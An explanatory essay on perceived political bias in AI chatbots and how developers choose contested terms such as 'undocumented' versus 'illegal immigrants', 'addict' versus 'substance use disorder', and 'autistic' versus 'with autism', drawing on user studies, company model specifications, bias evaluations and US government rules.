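Participants could have identified a bot's politics from its sources, without reading any text it wrote. The researchers never said that the bots were political, but a tutorial listed example sources for each. The left bot's included the Guardian and Mother Jones, and the right bot's included Breitbart and Fox News. In the answers, a blue badge marked each left-leaning source and a red badge marked each right-leaning one. The bots had instructions to express their side's principles and could search only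 outlets on that side, apart from a few fact-checking sites.

Even with all this help, participants recognized the bots' slant imperfectly. He and colleagues measured how far from their own politics each participant placed a bot. When a random rating of an opposing bot is paired with a random rating of a friendly one, the opposing bot is rated more distant only 29 percentage points more often than the friendly one. Since the ratings overlapped this much even with badges and familiar outlets, they would probably overlap more if the only cue were a single contested label.

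Recognising the bot's political lean also did little to stop people from believing it. Trust in a true headline rose by about one point on a five-point scale when the bot confirmed it, and fell by about as much when the bot wrongly called it false. The bot's perceived politics had a small effect on trust in true headlines that were far from the participant's own views, and no detectable effect on trust in false ones.

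A chatbot's political slant mattered far more when participants could choose which chatbot to use. In the second experiment, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. A chatbot that seems to have opposing politics may therefore lose users without losing much influence over those who stay.

### Counting arguments instead of asking users

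The Washington Post tested newer models on the questions from Westwood's study, but had a reporter judge the answers instead of the public. The reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43% and gave both sides in the other 57%, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

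The table compares the Post's results with the earlier user ratings for four companies. The two sets of data are more than a year apart, so the models differ.

| | Users' ratings, 2025 | The Post's count of arguments, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Strongest left slant | Only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers |
| xAI | Second-strongest left slant | More right-leaning answers than any other model, but left-leaning ones more often |
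| DeepSeek | Indistinguishable from neutral | Nearly as left-leaning as OpenAI |
| Google | Indistinguishable from neutral | Both sides in more than 90% of answers |

The two methods agree about OpenAI and Google and disagree about DeepSeek, perhaps because DeepSeek's models changed.

The methods can also disagree about a single answer. "Some people want illegal aliens deported, while others want to give them legal status" would count as presenting both sides under the Post's method, but many users would call it right-leaning because it uses the term "illegal aliens." An answer that argued only for deportation but used "immigrants without legal status" throughout would count as one-sided, even if some readers found its tone fair. Counting arguments deliberately excludes most of the effect this kind of vocabulary could have, while a user's rating includes that effect but can't separate it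 from the effects of the rest of the answer.

The Post's percentages also depend heavily on its instructions, which limited answers to 30 words. That is barely enough for one argument, and longer answers would probably have been more balanced. Anthropic objected that people don't use Claude the way the Post tested it. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers.

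The choice of questions also affects the ratings. One question was whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour. A model that simply opposed conquest would have scored as left-leaning, although many conservatives also oppose it.

The Post asked every question five times and had a language model classify the repeated answers. Its classifications matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, which shows that the coding was consistent, but the categories could still be a poor definition of political balance.

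### What perceived slant measures

Hall argues that users should judge bias because contested political questions have no correct answer to measure it against. He also thinks the public is unlikely to trust companies' own automated tests, in which models grade models. Asking people is the right way to find out whether they regard a chatbot as fair.

Critics can reply that ratings measure what raters expect to find. The hostile media effect, in which partisans see balanced coverage as biased against their own side, can explain part of why Republicans saw more left slant than Democrats did. But it also predicts that Democrats would see neutral answers as leaning right, so it cannot explain why they, too, mostly saw a lean to the left.

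Expectations can still have a strong effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken economic belief with ChatGPT, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. The stronger version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Donald Trump (shown to Democrats) or Nancy Pelosi (shown to Republicans).

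Both versions of the warning made people more likely to say afterwards that ChatGPT was biased against their party, although everyone used the same model with the same instructions. The stronger version also reduced persuasion by 28%. People who read it wrote more and argued more, which changed the chatbot's replies. But the warning came before the conversation, so it must have caused the difference, either directly or through the arguments it provoked.

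Westwood's participants didn't know which company's model they were rating, so opinions of Musk or Altman can't explain the ranking. If anything, Musk's reputation would have made Grok seem more conservative. But a general belief that AI is "woke" could have shifted every model's score to the left. That belief may not have been widespread at the time, because most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group had no strong opinion about chatbots' politics. If politicians keep attacking chatbots as biased, later surveys will be harder to interpret.

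The ratings are therefore good evidence of which models' answers the public finds more slanted, but weaker evidence of where the neutral point is. They do not measure whether an answer deserves trust. Hall accepts that people may see a correct answer as slanted and an incorrect one as neutral, and he suspects that a just-the-facts tone may itself seem biased. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor whom Schaul quotes, considers neutrality only one of several values and worries more about harm to vulnerable people.

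The ratings also do not show why a participant saw a slant. Someone who marks an answer as left-leaning may be objecting to its conclusion, a missing argument or the word "undocumented".

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have asked users to rate chatbot answers that differed only in a contested or specialist term. The closest precedent for varying a chatbot's way of speaking is *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), which tested how a model's use of a minority group's dialect or slang affects trust and reliance. Its participants included 498 speakers of African American English.

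A direct test could start from one answer of about 150 words on border policy and vary four things independently.

| What varies | Versions |
| --- | --- |
| Label in the answer | "undocumented immigrants", "illegal immigrants" or "immigrants without legal status" |
| Arguments | Both sides, or one side only |
| Label in the user's question | "undocumented" or "illegal" |
| Message beforehand | None, or a warning that critics call the chatbot biased against the reader's party |

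Varying the arguments would show whether a label affects ratings as much as leaving out a side does. Varying the question would show whether users mind the label itself or mind being corrected, as when they write "illegal" and the chatbot replies with "undocumented". The warning would make it possible to compare the effect of a word with that of an expectation. A parallel set of answers about drinking, with "alcohol use disorder", "alcoholism" or "a drinking problem", would test whether a clinical term seems political or merely cold.

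Before the experiment, people from both parties should check that the versions make the same factual claims. When Feroz and Kunst ran such a check, raters judged that even simple word swaps had changed a claim 24% of the time. Each participant should then read only one version, as a user would, because comparing versions draws attention to the label.

Participants should first say in their own words what the answer suggests about the chatbot and its maker. A question about political slant should come later because it would make them think of politics. They would then rate the answer's accuracy and their trust in it, and guess how the same chatbot would answer a question about the minimum wage. That guess would show whether they infer a wider set of values from the label. They could also choose which of two chatbots to use for another task, because a bot's lean mattered most for choice in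 He and colleagues' experiments. Finally, they would describe the immigrants themselves and give their own opinion on deportation, to test whether they had adopted the label or the view associated with it.

The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

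n = 15.7 / d²

people in each. A difference of 0.2 requires about 390 people per label, and a difference of 0.1 requires 1,570, or about 4,700 for three labels. The other factors can share the same participants, because each label appears equally often with every combination of them. Testing whether a label's effect differs by 0.1 between equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would take about four times as many.

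Developers could save money by having language models play the users, but the models can mispredict how people respond. Feroz and Kunst tested six models, giving each the age, politics and other characteristics of the real participants. All six predicted that milder words would make the headlines seem less biased and more trustworthy, but the real readers had shown no detectable change.

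## Published rules for choosing wording, tested on hard cases

Developers have to choose which labels their chatbots use in answers, though nobody seems to have tested how users react to the label alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long description of how their models should behave that includes a sentence about loaded words. The US government has set conditions for the models it buys, and journalists, doctors and campaigners have older rules.

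### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. On political and social topics, Anthropic wants Claude to "adopt neutral terminology over politically-loaded terminology where possible", give balanced information and avoid volunteering political opinions, so that people across the political spectrum will rightly see it as fair.

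Businesses that build products on Claude can change these defaults. A debate-practice site, for example, can have Claude argue only one side. A campaign group could presumably have its chatbot say "illegal aliens" in every answer, and a user who took this as a sign of Anthropic's politics would be wrong.

The constitution has no list of neutral words. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to rules, partly because they think training a model on a narrow rule can change its idea of what it is. In their example, a model that learns to recommend professional help whenever emotions come up, even when this doesn't serve the user, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. A model that learned to replace "addict" every time might similarly conclude that it cares more about using approved language than about the person. This is speculative, though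 the experiments with old bird names showed that a narrow change in vocabulary can have wide effects.

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to "avoid subjective terms unless quoting directly or citing specific sources" when an objective stance is appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to this rule. The August update clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which loaded terms often contain.

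A word can be subjective without being politically loaded, or loaded without being subjective. Read literally, OpenAI's rule against subjective wording would remove "gruesome" from an account of a murder, even though the word isn't partisan. It would leave the loaded term "undocumented" in an account of border policy, because anyone could check whether a person has papers. OpenAI's exception for quotation is useful because it lets a model report a partisan term as somebody else's.

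One of OpenAI's examples concerns the jirga, an assembly that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer calls it "a traditional council of elders", and the rejected one calls it "a tribal council" that modern courts should probably replace. OpenAI describes the rejected answer as judgemental. The opinion about courts would justify that description on its own, so the example doesn't show whether "tribal" is acceptable.

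It is also unclear whether a label is a matter of tone or of objectivity. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that its models may adapt their tone to the context without being told to, but should depart from objectivity only on explicit instructions. Someone who writes "illegals" in every message has given no such instruction, so the model may copy the word only if it is a matter of tone.

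### What the US government requires

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, neutral models do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

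The order bans no particular words, but its description of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. A strict reader could object to any answer containing those terms. But a model that avoided them couldn't properly summarize a lawsuit about systemic racism for an official, so the order is more plausibly aimed at answers that take the concept for granted.

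A developer couldn't learn neutral wording by imitating the order, which uses "transgenderism", a word many transgender people reject, and puts "misgender" in scare quotes. Presidents are free to use political language, but these choices show how hard it is to describe a dispute about bias in words that both sides accept.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to carry out the order. The December memo repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out "such as DEI", so it applies equally to right-wing dogmas. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it.

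Agencies must at least ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, guidance for users and a channel for complaints. They may also ask for bias test results and for system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The Office of Management and Budget suggests testing pairs of prompts on political topics, but it doesn't define a partisan judgement or mention terminology.

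Hickok (2026), writing for the legal publication Lawfare, objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves. The lack of a definition may matter more for wording. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model. Without an agreed list of words, the cautious course is therefore to avoid whatever terms current officials dislike, which is not the same as being neutral.

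### Guides for journalists, clinicians and campaigners

Older guides are more specific, and they disagree because they serve different people. The Associated Press (AP), whose ban on "illegal immigrant" softened some readers' views slightly, tells journalists to use "illegal" for actions, such as entering a country, and not for people. Outside quotations, it also rejects "undocumented", the term that many of the ban's supporters wanted. Instead, it has journalists describe what happened. That suits a reporter who knows whether a particular person crossed a border illegally or overstayed a visa, but a chatbot answering a general question has no particular person to describe.

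The US National Institute on Drug Abuse publishes a guide for people who write or talk about addiction. It replaces "addict" with "person with a substance use disorder", mainly to reduce stigma that might keep people from treatment. For accuracy, it also recommends "use" for illegal drugs and "misuse" for prescription medicines that people take in ways their doctors didn't intend.

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, an American organisation run by autistic people, favours "autistic person". Advocates of this form argue that autism shapes how someone perceives and thinks, so it isn't separate from the person. The drug institute's guide, by contrast, puts the person first to show that somebody has a problem rather than is the problem. Both arguments can be right, because many autistic people don't regard autism as a problem, while few people feel that way about heroin addiction.

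A developer who tells a model to follow expert guidance on inclusive language therefore also needs to specify whose guidance applies to which condition, and why.

### How the companies test their models

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, such as essays for and against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the responses on three measures.

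A model is even-handed if its responses for both sides are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It scores poorly if it writes three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The opposing perspectives measure records whether a response acknowledges counterarguments, and the third measure records refusals.

| | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
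| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% | Not stated |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% | Not stated |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Low scores for opposing perspectives aren't necessarily a fault, since a user who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the other side's case. The comparison between companies is rough because Claude, Grok and Llama were tested with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini were tested without any. Anthropic reports that these prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness.

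None of the measures scores terminology. Suppose one prompt asks for an essay in favour of deporting immigrants without legal status, and the other asks for an essay against it. A model that writes "undocumented immigrants" in both essays, with equal detail and evidence, could get full marks for even-handedness. So could a model that writes "illegal aliens" in both, or one that uses each side's preferred label in the essay for that side.

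Anthropic may want Claude to use each side's own label in this case, since it hopes Claude can describe each side's views "in ways that side would recognize and support". An opponent of immigration might not recognise his own argument if every sentence said "immigrants without legal status". The rule about neutral terminology therefore makes most sense for Claude's own descriptions, and much less for essays it writes on someone's behalf.

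Anthropic says a test that considered only length would miss one response using more persuasive language than the other. It says it didn't add more measures because word choice varies naturally between balanced answers, so with enough measures hardly any model would pass. That is a fair reason not to require identical wording, but it doesn't rule out a separate count of contested labels, which would be fairly easy to run on the same responses.

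The grader is another weak point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Graders that agree can still make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. The neutral tone had apparently misled the grader.

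Grok 4 was among the most even-handed models in Anthropic's results, while people in Westwood's study saw a strong left slant in xAI's models. The model versions may differ, but the two methods also measure different things. A model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean to one side when answering a question.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that focuses more on language. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. In the immigration example, the charged liberal version includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

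GPT-5 thinking grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, two older models, and reports bias scores about 30% lower for the GPT-5 models. Charged liberal questions affected the answers more than charged conservative ones did.

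Two of the faults restrict what a model can do with a loaded word. A model loses marks for dismissing the user if it answers the question about invasion by putting "invaded" in scare quotes, and for amplifying the user's stance if it adopts the invasion language and intensifies it. It can describe border crossings in its own words or report that some politicians call them an invasion. It is less clear how the grader would treat a model that quietly replaced "illegal immigrants" with "undocumented immigrants". Some users would feel that the model had dismissed their viewpoint, but the published definition does not settle whether this counts as dismissal.

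The test can't isolate the effect of a term, because the versions differ in much more than vocabulary. The mild conservative question is about the costs of "an open US border with Mexico", a phrase that implies the border is open. The neutral one is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. POLI-SHIFT is better suited for this because it kept the question and changed the contested terms.

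OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of political responses could show bias under the same estimate.

Outsiders can run such checks too. *SpecEval*, an audit from September 2025, tests whether a developer's models follow its published rules, using the developer's own model as the judge. It also includes judges and rules from other companies. Judges from other companies matter for vocabulary because a model that treats "undocumented" as the ordinary word will probably not flag it when another model from the same company uses it.

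### Five ways to choose a word

Since the companies' rules don't specify which words are neutral, a developer needs a further policy. Five simple options are to use the plainest word, the user's word, the described group's preferred word, the official or diagnostic term, or both competing terms with a short explanation.

Nearly everyone understands plain words, and few people associate them with a profession or a movement. A user who asks about a relative's "drinking problem" loses nothing if the answer uses that phrase. But plain words often carry the most contempt, because people use them in arguments as well as in conversation. "Addict" and "illegal immigrant," for example, are plainer than the phrases institutions have adopted to replace them.

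Copying the user's word avoids an implied rebuke. Someone who writes "my autistic brother" and gets an answer about "individuals with autism" may feel that the chatbot has corrected him about his own family. But the user's word may contain a false or disputed claim, and a chatbot that repeats the word seems to confirm the claim. Copying may also lead users on both sides of a political dispute to think the chatbot shares their politics.

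One argument for using a group's preferred word is that its members suffer most of the harm from a bad label and usually know more about its effects than outsiders do. But groups disagree internally, and someone has to decide who speaks for them. Preference also can't be the only criterion. Some of the people described by the term "minor-attracted person" prefer it, but most readers thought it was a terrible choice when Gemini used it.

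Official and diagnostic terms usually have written definitions, which makes an answer easier to check and helps users find the right form, clinic or statute. Their main weakness is that official wording can reflect the politics of the officials who choose it. US immigration law uses "alien" for anyone who is neither a citizen nor a national. The Biden administration told immigration agencies in 2021 to write "noncitizen" instead, and the Trump administration restored "alien" in 2025. A model that followed official usage would have changed its vocabulary twice while the statute stayed the same. In DeepSeek's answers on Taiwan, the slant came from the Chinese government's official wording.

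Naming both terms lets users recognise each one elsewhere and learn that people disagree about them. However, it makes the answer longer and adds a discussion of vocabulary that users may not want. The chatbot also still has to choose which term to use in the next sentence.

The table applies the policies to three invented messages. In the first, a man writes that he is an addict and used again last night after eight months. In the second, someone asks whether illegal immigrants pay taxes. In the third, a mother writes that her four-year-old son has autism and doesn't talk yet, and asks whether he will.

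| Policy | The man who used again | The question about taxes | The parent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plainest word | "You started using again" | "people living here illegally" | "children who aren't talking yet" |
| User's word | "Many addicts relapse" | "illegal immigrants" | "children with autism" |
| Group's preferred word | "addict" or "person in recovery", depending on the group | "undocumented immigrants", according to most advocacy groups | "autistic children", according to most autistic adults surveyed in the US |
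| Official or diagnostic term | "people with a substance use disorder" | "aliens who are unlawfully present" | "children with autism spectrum disorder" |
| Both terms | "addiction, or what doctors call a substance use disorder" | "immigrants without legal status, whom people call 'illegal' or 'undocumented'" | "autistic children, or children with autism" |

### A user who calls himself an addict

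The plainest policy works best here, because the chatbot is talking to the man and can call him "you". "You started using again after eight months" describes what happened without classifying him. The chatbot needs a noun only when it discusses other people.

Copying his word is riskier than it looks. Members of Narcotics Anonymous introduce themselves as addicts, and the word may remind him of what he has to deal with. But if the chatbot says "Many addicts relapse", it applies a description he chose for himself to other people. The chatbot can accept his word without repeating it.

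The diagnostic term avoids stigma, but using it can amount to a diagnosis. OpenAI asks its models to avoid both stigmatising language and diagnoses in conversations about mental health. "You have a substance use disorder" diagnoses the user from a single message. Talking about "people with a substance use disorder" in general is safer. OpenAI's approved answer to a question about dizziness is similar. It gives orthostatic hypotension as a typical cause, explains that the body is struggling to adapt to standing up, and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor.

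Replacing "addiction" with "substance use disorder" can also make an answer less accurate. The diagnosis requires only two of eleven criteria within a year, so it includes people with mild problems whom few would call addicts. A recovery rate for everyone with the disorder may therefore be far too optimistic for someone with a severe addiction.

His own word could also be wrong. Some people who take opioids for pain call themselves addicts because they feel ill when they stop. Clinicians call this physical dependence, and under the diagnostic manual, withdrawal doesn't count towards a disorder if the patient takes the medicine as prescribed. If the chatbot accepted "addict", it could send such a patient to the wrong kind of treatment, so it should ask what he took.

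That question is also urgent because, if the drug was an opioid, eight months without it will have lowered his tolerance, and his old dose could kill him. Explaining the rival terms at this point would be absurd, though it could help later if he needs to search for a clinic or fill in an insurance form. The experiments favouring person-first wording are only weak evidence against using "addict" here, since their participants were judging other people rather than reading about themselves.

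### A question about immigrants without legal status

This question is about a class of people, so it needs a noun. "Immigrants without legal status" is probably the best short label. It covers both people who crossed the border unlawfully and people who overstayed a visa, without implying anything about whether they deserve to stay.

It isn't perfectly neutral. Someone who wants stricter enforcement may object that it makes breaking the law sound like a paperwork problem. "People living in the country illegally", which is close to the AP's solution, avoids that objection by stating the violation, and some of the immigrants' supporters will dislike it for that reason. Both phrases are true of most of these people but differ in emphasis.

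Repeating each user's term would keep the conversation smooth, but the chatbot might then say "illegal immigrants" to one user and "undocumented immigrants" to another who asks the same question. If it always says "immigrants without legal status", both users get the same answer and neither hears the other side's label. Some users will notice that it avoided their word, but this is a milder correction than replacing it with the rival term.

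Naming both terms adds little to an answer about taxes. The model can say in one sentence that these immigrants pay sales taxes and that many also pay income tax, and a note on terminology would make that sentence harder to find. Explaining the terms is useful if the user asks why newspapers use different words, or is comparing two reports and may not realise that they describe the same people.

Legal terms sometimes have no safe substitute, though a phrase like "aliens who are unlawfully present" would be strange in a chatbot's answer. Suppose a user asks about federal benefits. The relevant law uses "qualified alien" for a specific list of immigration categories. An editor might change that to "legal immigrant", which sounds friendlier but is inaccurate. People with Temporary Protected Status, which lets nationals of some countries in crisis stay and work, are in the United States lawfully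 but aren't on the list. One of them could read the edited answer and apply for a benefit she can't get.

The better answer keeps the legal term and explains once that the law limits the benefit to "qualified aliens", a category that excludes some people who are in the country lawfully. A reader who dislikes the word "alien" can see that it comes from the statute. Quoting the term also fits OpenAI's exception for quotations.

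"Without legal status" is also imprecise. Many asylum seekers have permission to stay while they wait for a decision but have no settled status, and researchers differ on whether to count them. An answer that gives a number should specify whom the number includes, because no label can make that clear.

### A parent asking about an autistic child

There is no neutral wording here, because every ordinary label resembles either "autistic children" or "children with autism". "Children on the spectrum", for example, still puts the child first. Autistic adults generally prefer "autistic", but this child is four and hasn't expressed a preference, and the person reading the answer is his mother.

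A mother writes that her son "has autism" and asks whether he will ever speak. A chatbot can say "your son" for most of the answer and follow her wording when it needs a general label, as it could if she had written "my autistic son". Copying her wording does little harm here, because neither form makes a factual claim that the other denies. Using "autistic children" once or twice would also do little harm. Telling her that most autistic adults prefer a different word would be unkind, given what she has just asked.

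The same remark could help in another conversation. If she asks how to explain autism to him when he is older, it would be useful for her to know that many autistic adults call themselves autistic, and why. Whether to explain terms in an answer depends on whether the user is trying to choose words herself.

The label also matters less than the details it leaves out. Autism spectrum disorder includes children who never speak and adults who lecture for a living, so a general statement about autistic children won't answer her question. The relevant research is on children who weren't talking at about her son's age.

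Clinicians rate how much support an autistic person needs from level 1 to level 3, which means "very substantial support". They rate social communication and repetitive behaviour separately, and also record whether a child has a language impairment or an intellectual disability. Many autistic people dislike labels that rank them by how well they function, and a model might therefore leave the level out. But the parent may need it to get help from a school or insurer. Calling the boy "severely autistic" is plainer but no more respectful, and it combines the separate ratings.

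Describing what he needs works better in conversation. The chatbot can say that he doesn't yet use words and may need help to ask for food or say that something hurts. If a form requires the official level, the chatbot can give the one his clinicians have assigned, if there is one, but it should not guess the level from her message.

### Is neutral wording possible?

People who argue about neutral wording often mean different things by "neutral". A word might be neutral because it expresses no judgement, because it reveals nothing about the speaker, or because people on both sides accept it. "Alien", as the statute defines it, expresses no judgement. But it does reveal something about the speaker, since few people outside the law still use it without a political motive, and the two sides don't both accept it.

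Anthropic has trained Claude towards something like the second standard. One of the character traits that Anthropic lists is trying to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as a conservative or a liberal. In terms of Bayes' rule, a label T reveals nothing about a speaker's side only if

P(T given liberal) = P(T given conservative)

Few labels will meet this condition exactly. The table shows hypothetical figures for a population with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, in which each person uses one of three labels.

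| Label | Liberals who use it | Conservatives who use it | Chance that a user of the label is liberal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "undocumented immigrants" | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| "immigrants without legal status" | 30% | 15% | 67% |
| "illegal immigrants" | 10% | 75% | 12% |

In this example, liberals use the descriptive phrase twice as often, so hearing it raises a listener's estimate that the speaker is liberal from 50% to 67%. Hearing "undocumented" raises it to 86%. The descriptive phrase isn't neutral, but a developer would still have a good reason to choose it, because it shifts the estimate less.

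The best defence of Anthropic's rule is that "where possible" means choosing the least loaded of the available terms, so the rule can be useful even if no term is perfectly neutral. Askell and colleagues take a similar view of ethics in general. Where full neutrality isn't possible, they aim for value judgements that a wide range of people "can feel reasonably comfortable with".

A deeper objection is that choosing widely accepted words favours views that are already respectable. OpenAI makes much the same argument about silence, saying that refusing to discuss a divisive topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". The same could be true of vocabulary. Campaigners usually coin a term because they think the accepted one hides an injustice, and a model that uses only generally accepted terms will always start out using the wording they object to. This is a real drawback, but adopting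 new terms early would mean deciding which campaigns deserve to succeed, and doing so for millions of people at once.

The objection is strongest where the name contains the disputed claim. Opponents of abortion say "unborn child" because they believe that a fetus is a child, and a doctor who says "fetus" neither refutes nor accepts that belief. The choice between "reunification" and "unification" for Taiwan raises the same problem. In each pair, one term assumes less, which is a reason to prefer it, though the side whose term is not used will reasonably notice that the discussion no longer starts from its premise.

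A chatbot can reduce that disadvantage by using the less committal word in its own sentences and stating the other side's claim. An answer about abortion law can say "fetus" and also say that opponents of abortion regard it as a child with a right to life. They would still read a word they dislike, but they would also find their argument in the answer.
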